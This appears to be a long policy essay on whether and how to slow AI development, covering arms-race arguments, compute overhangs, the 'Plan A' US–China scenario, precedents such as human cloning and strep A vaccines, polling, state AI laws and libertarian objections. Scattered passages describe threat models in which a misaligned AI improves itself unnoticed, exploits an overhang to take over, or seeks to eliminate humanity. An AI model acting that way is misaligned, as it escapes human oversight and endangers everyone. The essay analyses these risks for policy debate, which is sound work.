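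The risk from foreign values is harder to quantify. Grace argued that almost any humans aided by vast intelligence would have a similar chance of creating a good world. Her friends answered that a foolish or hasty winner might first lock in a badly thought-out version of its values. Alexander agreed with Grace and went further in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023). He asked who had won the "race" for electricity or the car. Edison and Ford got rich, but every developed country now has both inventions, and the balance of power hardly changed. If AI is like these technologies, a country two years behind has slightly worse AI and can steal the advances it lacks.

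Who wins the race matters a great deal only if AI at some point improves itself to godlike ability almost overnight. But everyone Alexander knew who believed this would happen also expected doom, because no one could test and correct a system that rewrote itself many times in one night. He thought that if the system somehow stayed aligned, its owner would have so large a surplus to share that today's political quarrels would stop mattering. The owner would only need to not be a sadist and to take the machine's good advice. He thought Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all met this "low bar", and he would not reduce humanity's chance of survival at all to choose which of them won.

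This is a lot to assume about three powerful men and everyone who might replace them. Alexander argued that Xi had put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody can revolt against the owner of a superintelligence. But rulers have also persecuted people who posed no threat, for religious or ideological reasons. By November 2025 Alexander was less casual about the risk, writing that people who appreciate what superintelligence could do are naturally reluctant to let dictators have it. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), though, he still thought that things would probably go fine under most dictators with superintelligence.

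### Compute overhang and saving the lead for later

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected to Grace's essay for a different reason. He thought slowing AI would increase overhangs, making it easier for a future misaligned system to take over. A compute overhang is computing power that accumulates during a slowdown and allows a sudden jump when the slowdown ends. Suppose a ban on large training runs lasts three years. By the end, chips have improved so that the same money buys twice as much computing power, and researchers have found methods that need only a quarter as much to get the same result. The first lab to train a model after the ban can then make an eightfold jump that would otherwise have been spread over three years, and nobody has studied the systems in between.

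Shah's version included both chips and algorithms. Alexander described why the algorithms matter in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (March 2023), where he tried to reconstruct the company's reasoning. People can probably cope with an AI slightly smarter than they are, and would want a long time to study it before a much smarter one arrived. If researchers have already found the efficient methods, such an AI can get much smarter only by acquiring more computers, which are expensive and hard to hide. If researchers have held back, it may discover the methods itself and improve rapidly without anyone noticing. On this view, researchers should do a lot of AI research now.

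The size of the overhang a pause creates depends on what the pause stops, so Karnofsky wanted his ideal pause to cover chip production and algorithms as well as training. It also depends on how much room labs had to scale up when the pause began. Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, a small sum for a company the size of Microsoft or Google, so in 2023 a lab could have scaled up suddenly even without a pause. In November 2025 Alexander guessed that training GPT-6 would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. Companies already spending on that scale have less money left for a sudden jump, so an overhang would now come mainly from chips and ideas accumulated during the pause.

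The essay on OpenAI also sets out a more elaborate form of the race argument. Suppose the careful developers have a two-year lead, which they can spend on a pause at any time, but only once. Pausing just before AI becomes dangerous would give alignment researchers two years with systems that could actually design weapons, whereas pausing now would give them two more years to study how to keep chatbots from saying bad words. On this argument, the careful developers should go at full speed now and stop later. Going faster might also bring the first frightening accident sooner, leaving more time to react before something worse happens.

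Alexander doubted every step of this plan. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. He wrote that nobody had gained a commanding lead and that the research had just "moved everyone forward together". Forecasters at Metaculus had also moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. He suspected they had overreacted, but if they were right, alignment researchers had lost twelve of their twenty years. The researchers he asked said existing models already gave them plenty to work on. The plan also required companies that were racing now to start behaving responsibly once the stakes and the possible profits were much higher.

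Grace distrusted such plans for a more general reason. She argued that slowing a dangerous technology is good on most views of the world, whereas pushing an arms race forward is good only if a long and specific chain of reasoning is right, and terrible if it is wrong. She thought people who had considered the question only briefly should prefer slowing down. Alexander's 2022 essay had relied on keeping the careful labs ahead, but seven months later he no longer believed that any of them could stay ahead for long.

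OpenAI promised in its charter to stop racing in one case. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would help that project instead of competing with it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander thought this was a great start, but he wanted to know who would decide whether another project was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed.

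### Who was next in line

In 2022 Alexander and Yudkowsky both expected Facebook, now called Meta, to inherit the lead. It has not come close, although Fortune reported in October 2026 that it planned up to $145 billion of capital spending for the year. The strongest public models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (which includes DeepMind), the three developers that had been called capable of shame. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Salesforce has become a customer of OpenAI and Anthropic and builds products on their models.

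Alexander placed China last in 2022, but three years later it seemed to him much closer. The table shows his and Yudkowsky's estimates.

| Who estimated it, and when | Follower | Time behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, April 2022 | Facebook | About a year |
| Alexander, August 2022 (made-up dates) | Facebook; China | 4 years; 8 years |
| Alexander, March 2023 (language models) | Google, Facebook and Anthropic | A few months |
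| Alexander, November 2025 (from computing power) | China | 1–2 years |

These figures do not all measure the same thing, and the latest was a year old by the end of 2026. But Alexander's later estimates are still much shorter than the four and eight years in his example. If the three leaders stopped and everyone else carried on unaffected, the world might gain a year or two, or only months if another company was close behind.

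Everyone else would be affected too, though, because followers learn from leaders. Alexander's estimate for China came from *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), in which he wrote that each country's advances soon spread to the other or are stolen by it. Under the Chinese strategy, which he called "fast follow", China would accept somewhat worse models for about ten years while it caught up on chips, and would try to win by using AI in factories, robots and weapons. A country that relies on following will slow down when there is less to follow, although nobody knows by how much. Alexander based his figure of one or two years on a ten-to-one American advantage in computing power.

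He accepted for the sake of argument that there was a race and asked how much safety laws would affect it. California and New York were asking the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they found. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that did similar tests, had annual budgets of perhaps $5 million and $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a lab to do the same, about a thousandth of the cost of training GPT-6. People at the labs told him that delay and complexity would raise the cost to nearer 1% of training, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of laws. Together these would reduce a tenfold American advantage to about 9.8-fold.

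Selling advanced chips to China would have a far larger effect than safety laws would. Alexander cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if America sold China its better chips. Yet some of the loudest opponents of safety laws, who said they feared losing to China, supported the sales. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on another blog, praised this argument and included the inconsistency in its summary. A few weeks after Alexander's essay, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

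His arithmetic works for disclosure and testing, but it hardly applies to a pause, which would slow a lab's progress by far more than 2% while it lasted. Alexander recognised this and pointed out that most people who wanted a pause wanted China to join it. He also thought safety laws might help America in the race, because they required better protection against theft and because the tracking devices that safety advocates wanted on chips would make smuggling harder.

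### Stopping alone and stopping together

Much of the race argument is an objection to a pause in which only one side stops. Shah feared that a law might accidentally create such a pause. If the public demanded limits on companies that were building AGI, the limits might bind the labs with AGI safety teams but miss companies that dismissed the idea of AGI and said they were only building powerful tools. A law could avoid this by applying to any training run above a certain size, whatever the company calls it. In the forum debate of September 2023, a commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* wrote that a single company or country that announced a halt would not be credible without assurances and would probably do little about the wider race.

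In March 2026 Alexander satirised the debate in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, in which a supporter proposes that America negotiate a mutual, enforceable pause with China and an opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would be suicidal. Alexander wrote that almost nobody wanted a unilateral pause, and quoted PauseAI, Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger in support. When readers objected to the title, he replied in *Open Thread 427* that there were good objections to a pause, but most public debate didn't get as far as discussing them.

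Holly Elmore is one of the few people who think unilateral pauses would make the world safer than no pause. She considers a pause by everyone the ideal, but has said that she thinks even unilateral pauses would slow development worldwide. Whether she is right depends on how much trailing developers rely on the leading ones.

Even in a pure arms race, both players in Grace's games gain if they can bind each other to stop. Each gets 0 if neither builds and −1 − 10*p* if both build, which is less than 0 however small *p* is. The race argument gives Alice a good reason not to abstain on her own, but no reason to refuse a deal that Bob cannot cheat on, if one is available.

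Alexander has moved towards a deal of this kind. In *My AI Opinions* he estimated a 20% chance, given current safety efforts, that the first AIs powerful enough to defeat humanity would want to eliminate it, and a 50% chance if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encouraged. He also estimated that a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would lower the risk of doom by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team in a hurry. These estimates support his 2022 argument that it matters a lot whether the winner is careful, although a careful developer in a close race doesn't have years to work.

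He still had some of his old worries. A badly designed pause might create overhangs or cede the race to countries that did not join, and activists might spend their energy attacking the most safety-conscious labs. A long pause would also leave more time for other disasters. For a thirty-year pause, he made up figures of 5% each for destruction by biological weapons, nuclear war and social decline, which together come close to his estimate of the risk from AI. He thought even a thirty-year pause was probably worth it, and that a five-year pause was a "no-brainer". He supported activism for a pause "nervously but committedly".

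The scheme Alexander had promised readers appeared in July 2026. *Introducing Plan A* presents a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, in which America and China agree to regulate AI together. Alexander contributed some of the writing. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China might accept because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Both countries take control of the supply of new chips, trace the old ones and move them all into data centres that each side can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI together, which avoids the sudden jump that would follow the end of a complete halt.

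The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Anyone who hid the rest would need more than a decade to build anything decisive with them. The hidden chips therefore limit how slowly the two countries can go, as does the chance that the agreement collapses, or that better chips and algorithms eventually let small groups build dangerous systems in secret. In the scenario, the two countries pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, and spend roughly ten years using those AIs to solve alignment before going further.

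Some people at the leading labs now want to slow down as well. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards, and he called for governments to make international coordination a top priority. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had cited its competitors when it gave up its own promise to stop.

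## Belief that progress could not be slowed

Pachocki's hope that developers will slow down together assumes that somebody can slow AI at all. In 2022 many people in the AI risk community doubted this. Their doubts ran together four claims that are easier to judge separately:

- Technology follows a path that nobody can block for long.
- Ordinary people will never accept the case for AI risk.
- Governments cannot usefully regulate something they do not understand.
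- A delay of a few years is worthless.

A person can believe one of these four claims and reject the rest. For example, someone who thinks AGI is inevitable may still want ten more years to prepare for it, and someone who thinks voters are easy to frighten may expect them to demand useless laws. Grace disputed all four.

### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) carefully stated the idea of inevitability as the technological completion conjecture. He conjectured that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argued that funding one field instead of another changes the order in which capabilities arrive, but that a neglected technology still gets easier to develop as instruments and general understanding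 improve, until even a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom noted that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to reach, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. He added that people who have a capability might not use it.

The conjecture gives no dates, so it would be true whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2300. It is also about capabilities. A safe AI might provide the same capabilities as a dangerous one, and then nobody would need to build the dangerous one. People who think slowing AI is futile need the stronger claim that blocking research hardly affects even the timing. In a later book, Bostrom described scientists who make this claim whenever a policymaker threatens their funding, though Grace thought he seemed to reject it himself.

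Some supporters of delay accept that superintelligence is coming. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project think people cannot prevent it but can slow it down until the world is ready. They propose delaying it until 2040.

Yudkowsky's argument was specific to AI and included a timetable. In a passage of *AGI Ruin* that Grace quotes, he wrote that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If all the powerful developers refrain together, he wrote, that "just delays this time limit", unless both hardware and software progress stop completely across the whole Earth.

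This is a good argument against relying on a few companies to abstain. It is less persuasive about the two years, because the followers get many of their methods from the leaders and would presumably take longer if the leaders stopped. It also doesn't show that the delay would be useless.

### Technologies that people have held back

Grace thought experience contradicted the idea that AI progress was inevitable, because the world "barely pursues any technologies". Most possible machines, such as one that spreads caviar on roads, are worthless, and nobody builds them. She argued that a superintelligence would be worthless too if it would probably kill whoever switched it on. Someone might still build it by mistake, but no deep economic force would push them to.

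She accepted that decision-makers might see things differently, for instance if they expected to profit before the disaster came. So she also listed valuable technologies that seemed to have slowed drastically because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), new recreational drugs and a good deal of medical research. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

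Grace presented her list as guesses. Two of her examples, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, hold up fairly well, but their details change what they imply about AI.

She thought human reproductive technology was a notable case because countries had barely pursued it, even though it would make them more competitive and they had not explicitly coordinated to avoid it. As of September 2026, thirty years after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, there was still no scientific evidence that anyone had cloned a human being (Lin, 2026, *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*).

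Governments did try to coordinate. In *The global governance of human cloning*, Langlois (2017) recounts how France and Germany asked the United Nations in 2001 for a binding treaty against cloning babies. Some states feared that such a treaty would implicitly approve cloning embryos for research, while others wanted to do that research and could not support a wider ban. After four years, the General Assembly instead adopted an ambiguous, non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, then spent another four years on the question before dropping it.

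The failure of the treaty helps Grace's case, because many countries banned cloning on their own and nobody is known to have produced a clone, even though diplomats could not agree on what to prohibit. But there was little temptation to clone people. Langlois notes that people on both sides of the debate mostly agreed that cloning was then too dangerous for mother and child. A government that wanted cloned geniuses would have had to wait about twenty years for them to grow up.

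Strep A, the bacterium in Grace's example, causes sore throats and, through rheumatic fever, fatal heart disease. Grace wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s to the 2000s, despite 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. Her figure is reasonable. *The potential global cost-effectiveness of prospective Strep A vaccines* suggests that annual deaths may exceed 500,000, and *A Strep A vaccine global demand and return on investment forecast* estimates 639,000. These figures cover all deaths from strep A, though, and nobody knows how many an earlier vaccine would have prevented.

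Her word "banned" is more doubtful. Some medical researchers use it too, including in *An Experimental Group A Streptococcus Vaccine That Reduces Pharyngitis and Tonsillitis*. But the FDA wrote its 1979 rule for a group of old bacterial mixtures, which companies sold for colds, asthma and arthritis without being able to show what was in them. The agency's expert advisers said they were not condemning the purified vaccines then in trials. The FDA explained in *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005) that it had never intended the rule to cover properly tested new vaccines. Developers had thought it did, so the FDA withdrew the rule in 2006.

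Walkinshaw, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape*, report that purified vaccines were up to 89% effective in 1970s studies that deliberately exposed volunteers to the bacterium. They think the rule, which was misunderstood, unintentionally held up the field, and that its effects lingered for a decade after the FDA withdrew it. In early 2023, only eight candidates were in development.

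The strep A case shows that a short rule can slow research for a generation without really forbidding it, and how much harm this can do when the technology would have saved lives. As a guide to AI, the case has the same weakness as cloning, because the disease mostly kills people in poor countries, so drug companies had little commercial reason to fight the rule.

### Whether AI is more like cloning or like oil

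Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, the group that published Grace's essay, later studied three of these technologies in more depth. His colleague Rick Korzekwa drew out the lessons in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, first published in April 2023. The estimates of value below come from the group's running list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
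|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened it |
| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers with Covid-19 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards risk blame for a bad approval but not for a bad refusal |

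Korzekwa concluded that social norms can hold back a technology even when a lot of money is at stake, especially if they support enforceable rules. For example, an oil executive who secretly sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere to protect his business would be seen as a villain. A few respected scientists can have a lot of influence early on. Research on geoengineering was close to taboo until the editor of a major climate journal went against this norm, and within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

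He mainly doubted that anyone had really been tempted. Society would gain from a cooler climate or an earlier vaccine, but no single company could keep most of that gain. He expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. He estimated that annual AI funding worldwide was then around $100 billion. Meta's capital spending alone may exceed that in 2026.

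Fossil fuels are the obvious example of a dangerous but very profitable technology. A reader of Grace's essay pointed out that they are hard to restrict because the whole economy already runs on them, whereas governments could limit genetically modified crops while these were still new and hardly anyone would miss them. In December 2022, when ChatGPT was three weeks old, AI was more like the crops. The economy has since come to depend on it much more. But a pause on building more capable systems would leave the existing ones running, so it would disrupt people's lives much less than shutting down the oil wells would.

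Nuclear technology is closer to AI in military value than cloning or oil is, and Grace considered the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons an impressive example of coordination. Those limits have worked partly because reactors are hard for governments to hide. Korzekwa thought the lessons of nuclear power would apply best if powerful AI also needs large facilities that inspectors can find, though he noted that a data centre training an AI might look much like one updating a search engine. Countries can also break a norm in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it researched biological weapons.

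He also saw a difference that would remain even if the inspectors were good. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the waste they produce. But one powerful AI system might endanger everybody, in which case a campaign as successful as the one against nuclear power would still not be enough.

### Persuading people

Grace thought the world could coordinate without every country signing a treaty and then resisting a constant temptation to cheat. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, for example, because almost nobody wants to eat it and everybody knows it is a bad idea. People also avoid Victorian clothes, which many of them find more beautiful than modern ones, because it would now be strange to wear them. She thought that if AGI would be a disaster for anyone who built it, spreading accurate information could be enough to stop people from building it. Even if it wouldn't,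 disapproval might put researchers off, and countries with similar interests might pass similar laws without a central agreement.

Another reader replied that the sand comparison is too easy. A lab usually has to decide whether to build a system 1% better than the best existing one. Most of the time this goes well, and nobody knows which step would be fatal. If 99 labs judge the next step too dangerous, a single lab that disagrees can still take it.

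Grace also guessed that convincing the ten most important lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. She now seems to have been wrong. The heads of the three leading labs signed the 2023 statement on extinction and then sped up, although they may have been less convinced than their signatures implied.

Grace was more successful in predicting how the public would react. The pessimists thought the case for AI risk was so sophisticated that only an intellectual elite could follow it, but she had never had trouble explaining it to strangers. A make-up artist had ranted to her at length about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago had agreed excitedly and shown her a book he was reading on the subject. She suspected that the immovable sceptics were mostly intellectuals who argued with AI risk people on Twitter. Her sample was tiny, and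 she was not confident in her impression, particularly for countries she knew less well.

By 2026, poll results were mostly consistent with her view. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

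Expressing concern to a pollster takes little effort, however, and the fear of extinction does not seem to move many people to act. Social Change Lab tested this in March 2026 by randomly assigning 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measuring how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, and human extinction came last with 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so people were ready to act on AI, though mainly for reasons other than the extinction risk that worried the AI risk community.

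The same difference appears outside experiments. A petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre, at a time when PauseAI's largest protest had drawn about 300 people. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching through London. Politicians may also respond differently from the public. With a team of three, the campaign group ControlAI won the public support of more than a hundred British parliamentarians by citing the risk of extinction.

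This evidence suggests that the community was wrong to think it could not convince people, but it had better reason to doubt that the people it convinced would pressure governments.

### Regulation by people who do not understand AI

Another objection to involving governments was that regulators know little about advanced AI, partly because nobody knows much about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Regulators might persist in enforcing the wrong rules, and a frightened public might demand measures that did nothing about the real danger.

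Grace replied that people need to understand very little about a technology to obstruct it, just as breaking a car takes much less knowledge than making it run well. Ill-informed regulations slow down whole industries every day, usually by accident, and public dislike held back genetic engineering although few of its opponents could have explained how it works. She therefore expected that even poorly aimed efforts would slow AI on the whole.

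The strep A rule supports Grace on this point, since it obstructed vaccines it was not meant to restrict. But the developers it discouraged were the careful ones with purified vaccines, and a clumsy AI law might similarly burden safety researchers more than anyone else. Her reply works better for someone who wants less AI research of every kind than for someone who wants alignment research to catch up with capabilities research.

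Opposition to data centres is a current example of people without expertise obstructing AI development. A Gallup poll in May 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one near them, and local campaigns stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. Most of the campaigners were worried about water, electricity bills and noise. If the companies can't build elsewhere, these campaigners may have slowed AI more than anyone who set out to slow it.

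American states have written mild laws aimed at catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice and a year later signed a lighter bill, SB 53, which requires the biggest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Alex Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiations brought it close to California's law.

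In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI regulation, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Lawmakers evidently could learn enough to write a workable rule. But neither state's law limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one. SB 53 passed partly because it required less than SB 1047, which had failed, so these laws are poor evidence that a legislature would vote for a slowdown.

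In November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer rights organisation, and other nonprofits went to court instead, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. Their evidence includes warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

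A consumer law is unlikely to stop AGI. Still, this demand for a halt comes from established organisations outside the AI risk community, which hardly anyone expected in 2022. The executives' warnings did not make them slow down, but other people can now use those warnings against them.

### What a few years would buy

Grace accepted that AGI would probably arrive eventually and that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years. She thought even this could easily be worth it, because safety research and policy work would continue in the meantime. One extra year would also give people eight billion person-years, of which they would need to spend only a tiny part usefully. She argued that a year's delay might lead to further delays, since governments that can't cooperate now might be able to later, and opinion can change very fast when evidence is pouring in, as it did in February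 2020 with Covid. She also noted that regulation and public distaste often slow things by much more than a year or two.

She suspected the community of a bad mental habit, treating any force that isn't zero as unlimited. By that reasoning, a delay is useless unless it is permanent, and so is a law that would miss even one dangerous project. She conceded that this suspicion might be very unfair. But the habit does mislead people here, because even a small reduction in the risk is worth a lot. If an extra year lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million of today's eight billion people in expectation. To get the net benefit, one would have to subtract whatever good a safe AI would have done in that year.

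Yudkowsky's remark about a textbook from a hundred years in the future implies that more time would help. On that view, a two-year delay would provide only a small part of the time people need, but a very long delay might provide enough.

Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst who had long moved in rationalist circles, denied that buying time would help in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). He wrote that supporters of a slowdown could not explain how going slower would produce more care. They assumed that society would be better prepared in 2032 than in 2027, but he thought American institutions were getting worse. He thought the Eisenhower administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than the Obama administration, and the Obama administration better than the Biden administration. Because nobody knew when AGI would come, he argued, an arbitrary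 delay could easily move it into a less competent period. He thought people worried about AGI would do better to repair universities, companies and government departments, which would be useful whenever AGI came.

He also expected lobbying to backfire. If activists convinced the US government that AI was the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, he thought it would fund AI for military purposes, probably employing the same researchers, rather than regulate AI to a halt. He said the government had funded every powerful new technology for military purposes for a hundred years.

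As evidence, he pointed out that the community had warned technology entrepreneurs about superintelligence, and some of them had then set out to build it. He recalled asking two leading rationalists in 2013, one of them the head of MIRI, why their awareness campaign wouldn't speed up AI. Both agreed that it might, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this risk.

Readers on LessWrong replied that *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* had mistaken the purpose of delay. They said most people who wanted to buy time wanted it for technical work on alignment, which accumulates in a way that good government does not. This seems to be the right answer to the essay's point about institutions, because a result that researchers prove in 2028 will still hold in 2032, regardless of who is president. But it depends on alignment research making progress, and one participant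 in the discussion had become pessimistic about solving the open problems even with a hundred years of work.

Another reader compared AGI to an asteroid, which is worth preparing for even if nobody knows when it will hit. A commenter discussing the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum expected a dangerous technology to cause a series of smaller accidents first, and thought slower development would leave more time to learn from them. Learning from accidents is the kind of mechanism Landau-Taylor said was missing.

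The readers found his prediction about the military harder to accept. One suggested that government interest might favour safety, because the safety budget of about $0.1 billion a year can grow many times over, while the roughly $200 billion going into capabilities cannot. But a government could also spend the money on weapons and call it safety. Another participant said that worries about military use had kept the community mostly away from governments until two or three years earlier.

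At the end of 2026 private companies still led AI development in America. That doesn't refute Landau-Taylor, who predicted what would happen once the government became convinced that AI was too dangerous to leave to them. His argument is strongest against a campaign that tells officials how powerful AI will be and leaves them to decide what to do. It is weaker against a specific demand, such as a cap on training runs that also binds the military.

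### The double standard

Grace was less concerned that these objections were weak than that people accepted them so quickly, when the same people had put enormous effort into overcoming the obstacles in alignment. She compared this to inviting a friend to the beach. A keen friend finds towels and a car, while a reluctant one mentions a parcel that is due, then the wind, then a jacket that needs washing, and once you have dealt with all of these, says it will soon be dinner time. If people had treated technical safety that way, she wrote, there would be no AI safety community, because Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and gone home.

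Individual members of the community had defensible reasons to choose alignment research over trying to slow AI. Many were programmers and mathematicians, and it is reasonable to work on what one is good at. A failed campaign can also leave behind a bad law or a hostile industry, while a failed proof does little harm. But these reasons do not explain why almost nobody had seriously examined slowing AI, which was Grace's complaint. The technical route was not harmless either, since the belief that careful people should build AGI first had helped to start the labs, and Open Philanthropy had directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

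As hope for alignment faded, some of the pessimists turned to politics after all. Yudkowsky had written that refraining from building advanced AI would only delay catastrophe, but within a year he was asking governments for a worldwide ban.

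## Libertarian instincts and attachment to technology

Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban even though he leans libertarian and, on most subjects, wants governments to interfere less. The AI risk community has a reputation for such views. A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion described the Bay Area's rationalists as a hive of libertarians, optimistic about technology and convinced that governments don't know what they are doing. These views might explain why the community didn't oppose the labs, since doing so would have meant asking for regulation and obstructing a new technology.

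The description combines distrust of government, a general belief that technology improves life, and a personal stake in what AGI might bring. Many people have all three, but the three lead to different conclusions. Someone who only distrusts government can still talk a friend out of a job at OpenAI, because that doesn't involve the government. Someone who thinks nearly all new technology is good may dislike even that conversation. Someone who hopes AGI will cure ageing has reason to want it built soon but also safely.

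### Distrust of government

Alexander's libertarian instincts did not decide his position on AI regulation. His 2022 essay discussed rules that would let only three big companies research AGI. As "a sort-of-libertarian", he hated the idea, but as a "sort-of-utilitarian", someone who judges actions by their effect on everyone's wellbeing, he would accept it if necessary. He felt the same about data ownership laws, which might slow AI by letting people keep their writing out of training data. He also imagined an alliance with trade unions, campaigners for fair algorithms and conservatives who dislike technology. The biggest problem he saw with regulation was that American rules don't bind China, which is not a specifically libertarian objection.

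Another LessWrong user, a self-described libertarian who asks for AI regulation, considered the two positions consistent. Many libertarians oppose regulation because it tends to slow technology and economic growth, but he reasoned that slowing a particular technology is desirable if it is likely to kill everyone. He only wanted time for technical work, and thought that clumsy government could provide it. He did not expect officials to solve ethics or to catch a dangerous system before its release.

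Other libertarians object to regulation on the principle that it violates people's freedom, whatever its results. Nate Soares of MIRI, writing as So8res (2023), started from the saying that your right to swing your fists ends where my nose begins in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*. He wrote that in a saner world, AI labs would have to buy "apocalypse insurance", at a price that made reckless behaviour unaffordable.

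Under this scheme, if each of eight billion lives is worth $1 million, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would cost a lab about $8 billion. A 5% chance, the lower of the medians in Grace's survey of researchers, would cost about $400 trillion, several times the world's annual output. A strict defender of property rights who accepts the survey's figure would therefore end up supporting something close to a ban. Soares did not expect any government to adopt the scheme.

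Distrust of government can also come from seeing how governments handle other risks. Readers of Grace's essay brought up gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. One reader wrote that governments were still funding this research even though anyone can see the risk and the world had just been through a pandemic. He could not explain this and concluded that he should be more cynical about nearly everything. Another reader replied that the United States had imposed costly limits on selling AI chips to China but had done nothing comparable about viruses.

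Others feared that regulation would increase the risk from AI. A commenter on *We can prevent progress* was sure the American government could severely slow AI development with red tape, but suspected that it would slow safety research even more. Given the recent conduct of Anthropic and of the government, the commenter did not want to give the government more control. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells several very short stories about how heavy regulation could make matters worse, and compares proposing a policy without looking for its drawbacks to propaganda.

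The libertarian who wanted regulation included an example, suggested by someone who had read his draft, of how regulation could be a mistake. In the example, AGI arrives in ten years without regulation, with a 90% chance that it destroys humanity and a 10% chance of a utopia led by a technology executive. With regulation, AGI arrives in twenty years and the chance of destruction falls to 80%, but if anyone aligns it, there is a 75% chance that the result is an authoritarian dystopia. The chance of a good outcome therefore falls from 10% to 5%, although humanity is more likely to survive.

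Regulation would be the better choice in this example if the chance of dystopia were below 50%, or if one thought a dystopia that might eventually end was much better than extinction. But the example shows that a person can believe in a 90% risk and still have a coherent reason to keep governments out. The reason is concern about who would control an aligned AI, which has little to do with the usual complaints about red tape.

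People who share these libertarian instincts but not the fear of AI tend to be much less open to regulation. *Before Leviathan Wakes*, whose author describes himself as both a classical liberal and a conservative, opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". He is intrigued by the possibility that AI might one day perform enough of the state's core functions to allow new forms of civilisation.

### How many libertarians there were

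In LessWrong's survey of its users, which Alexander used to run, about a third of respondents called themselves libertarians in 2011 and about a quarter in 2014, when social democrats were the largest group. By comparison, the Pew Research Center found in 2014 that 11% of American adults used the label and knew what it meant. Effective altruists are further to the left. In surveys by the research group Rethink Priorities, around seven in ten placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and fewer than one in ten chose "libertarian".

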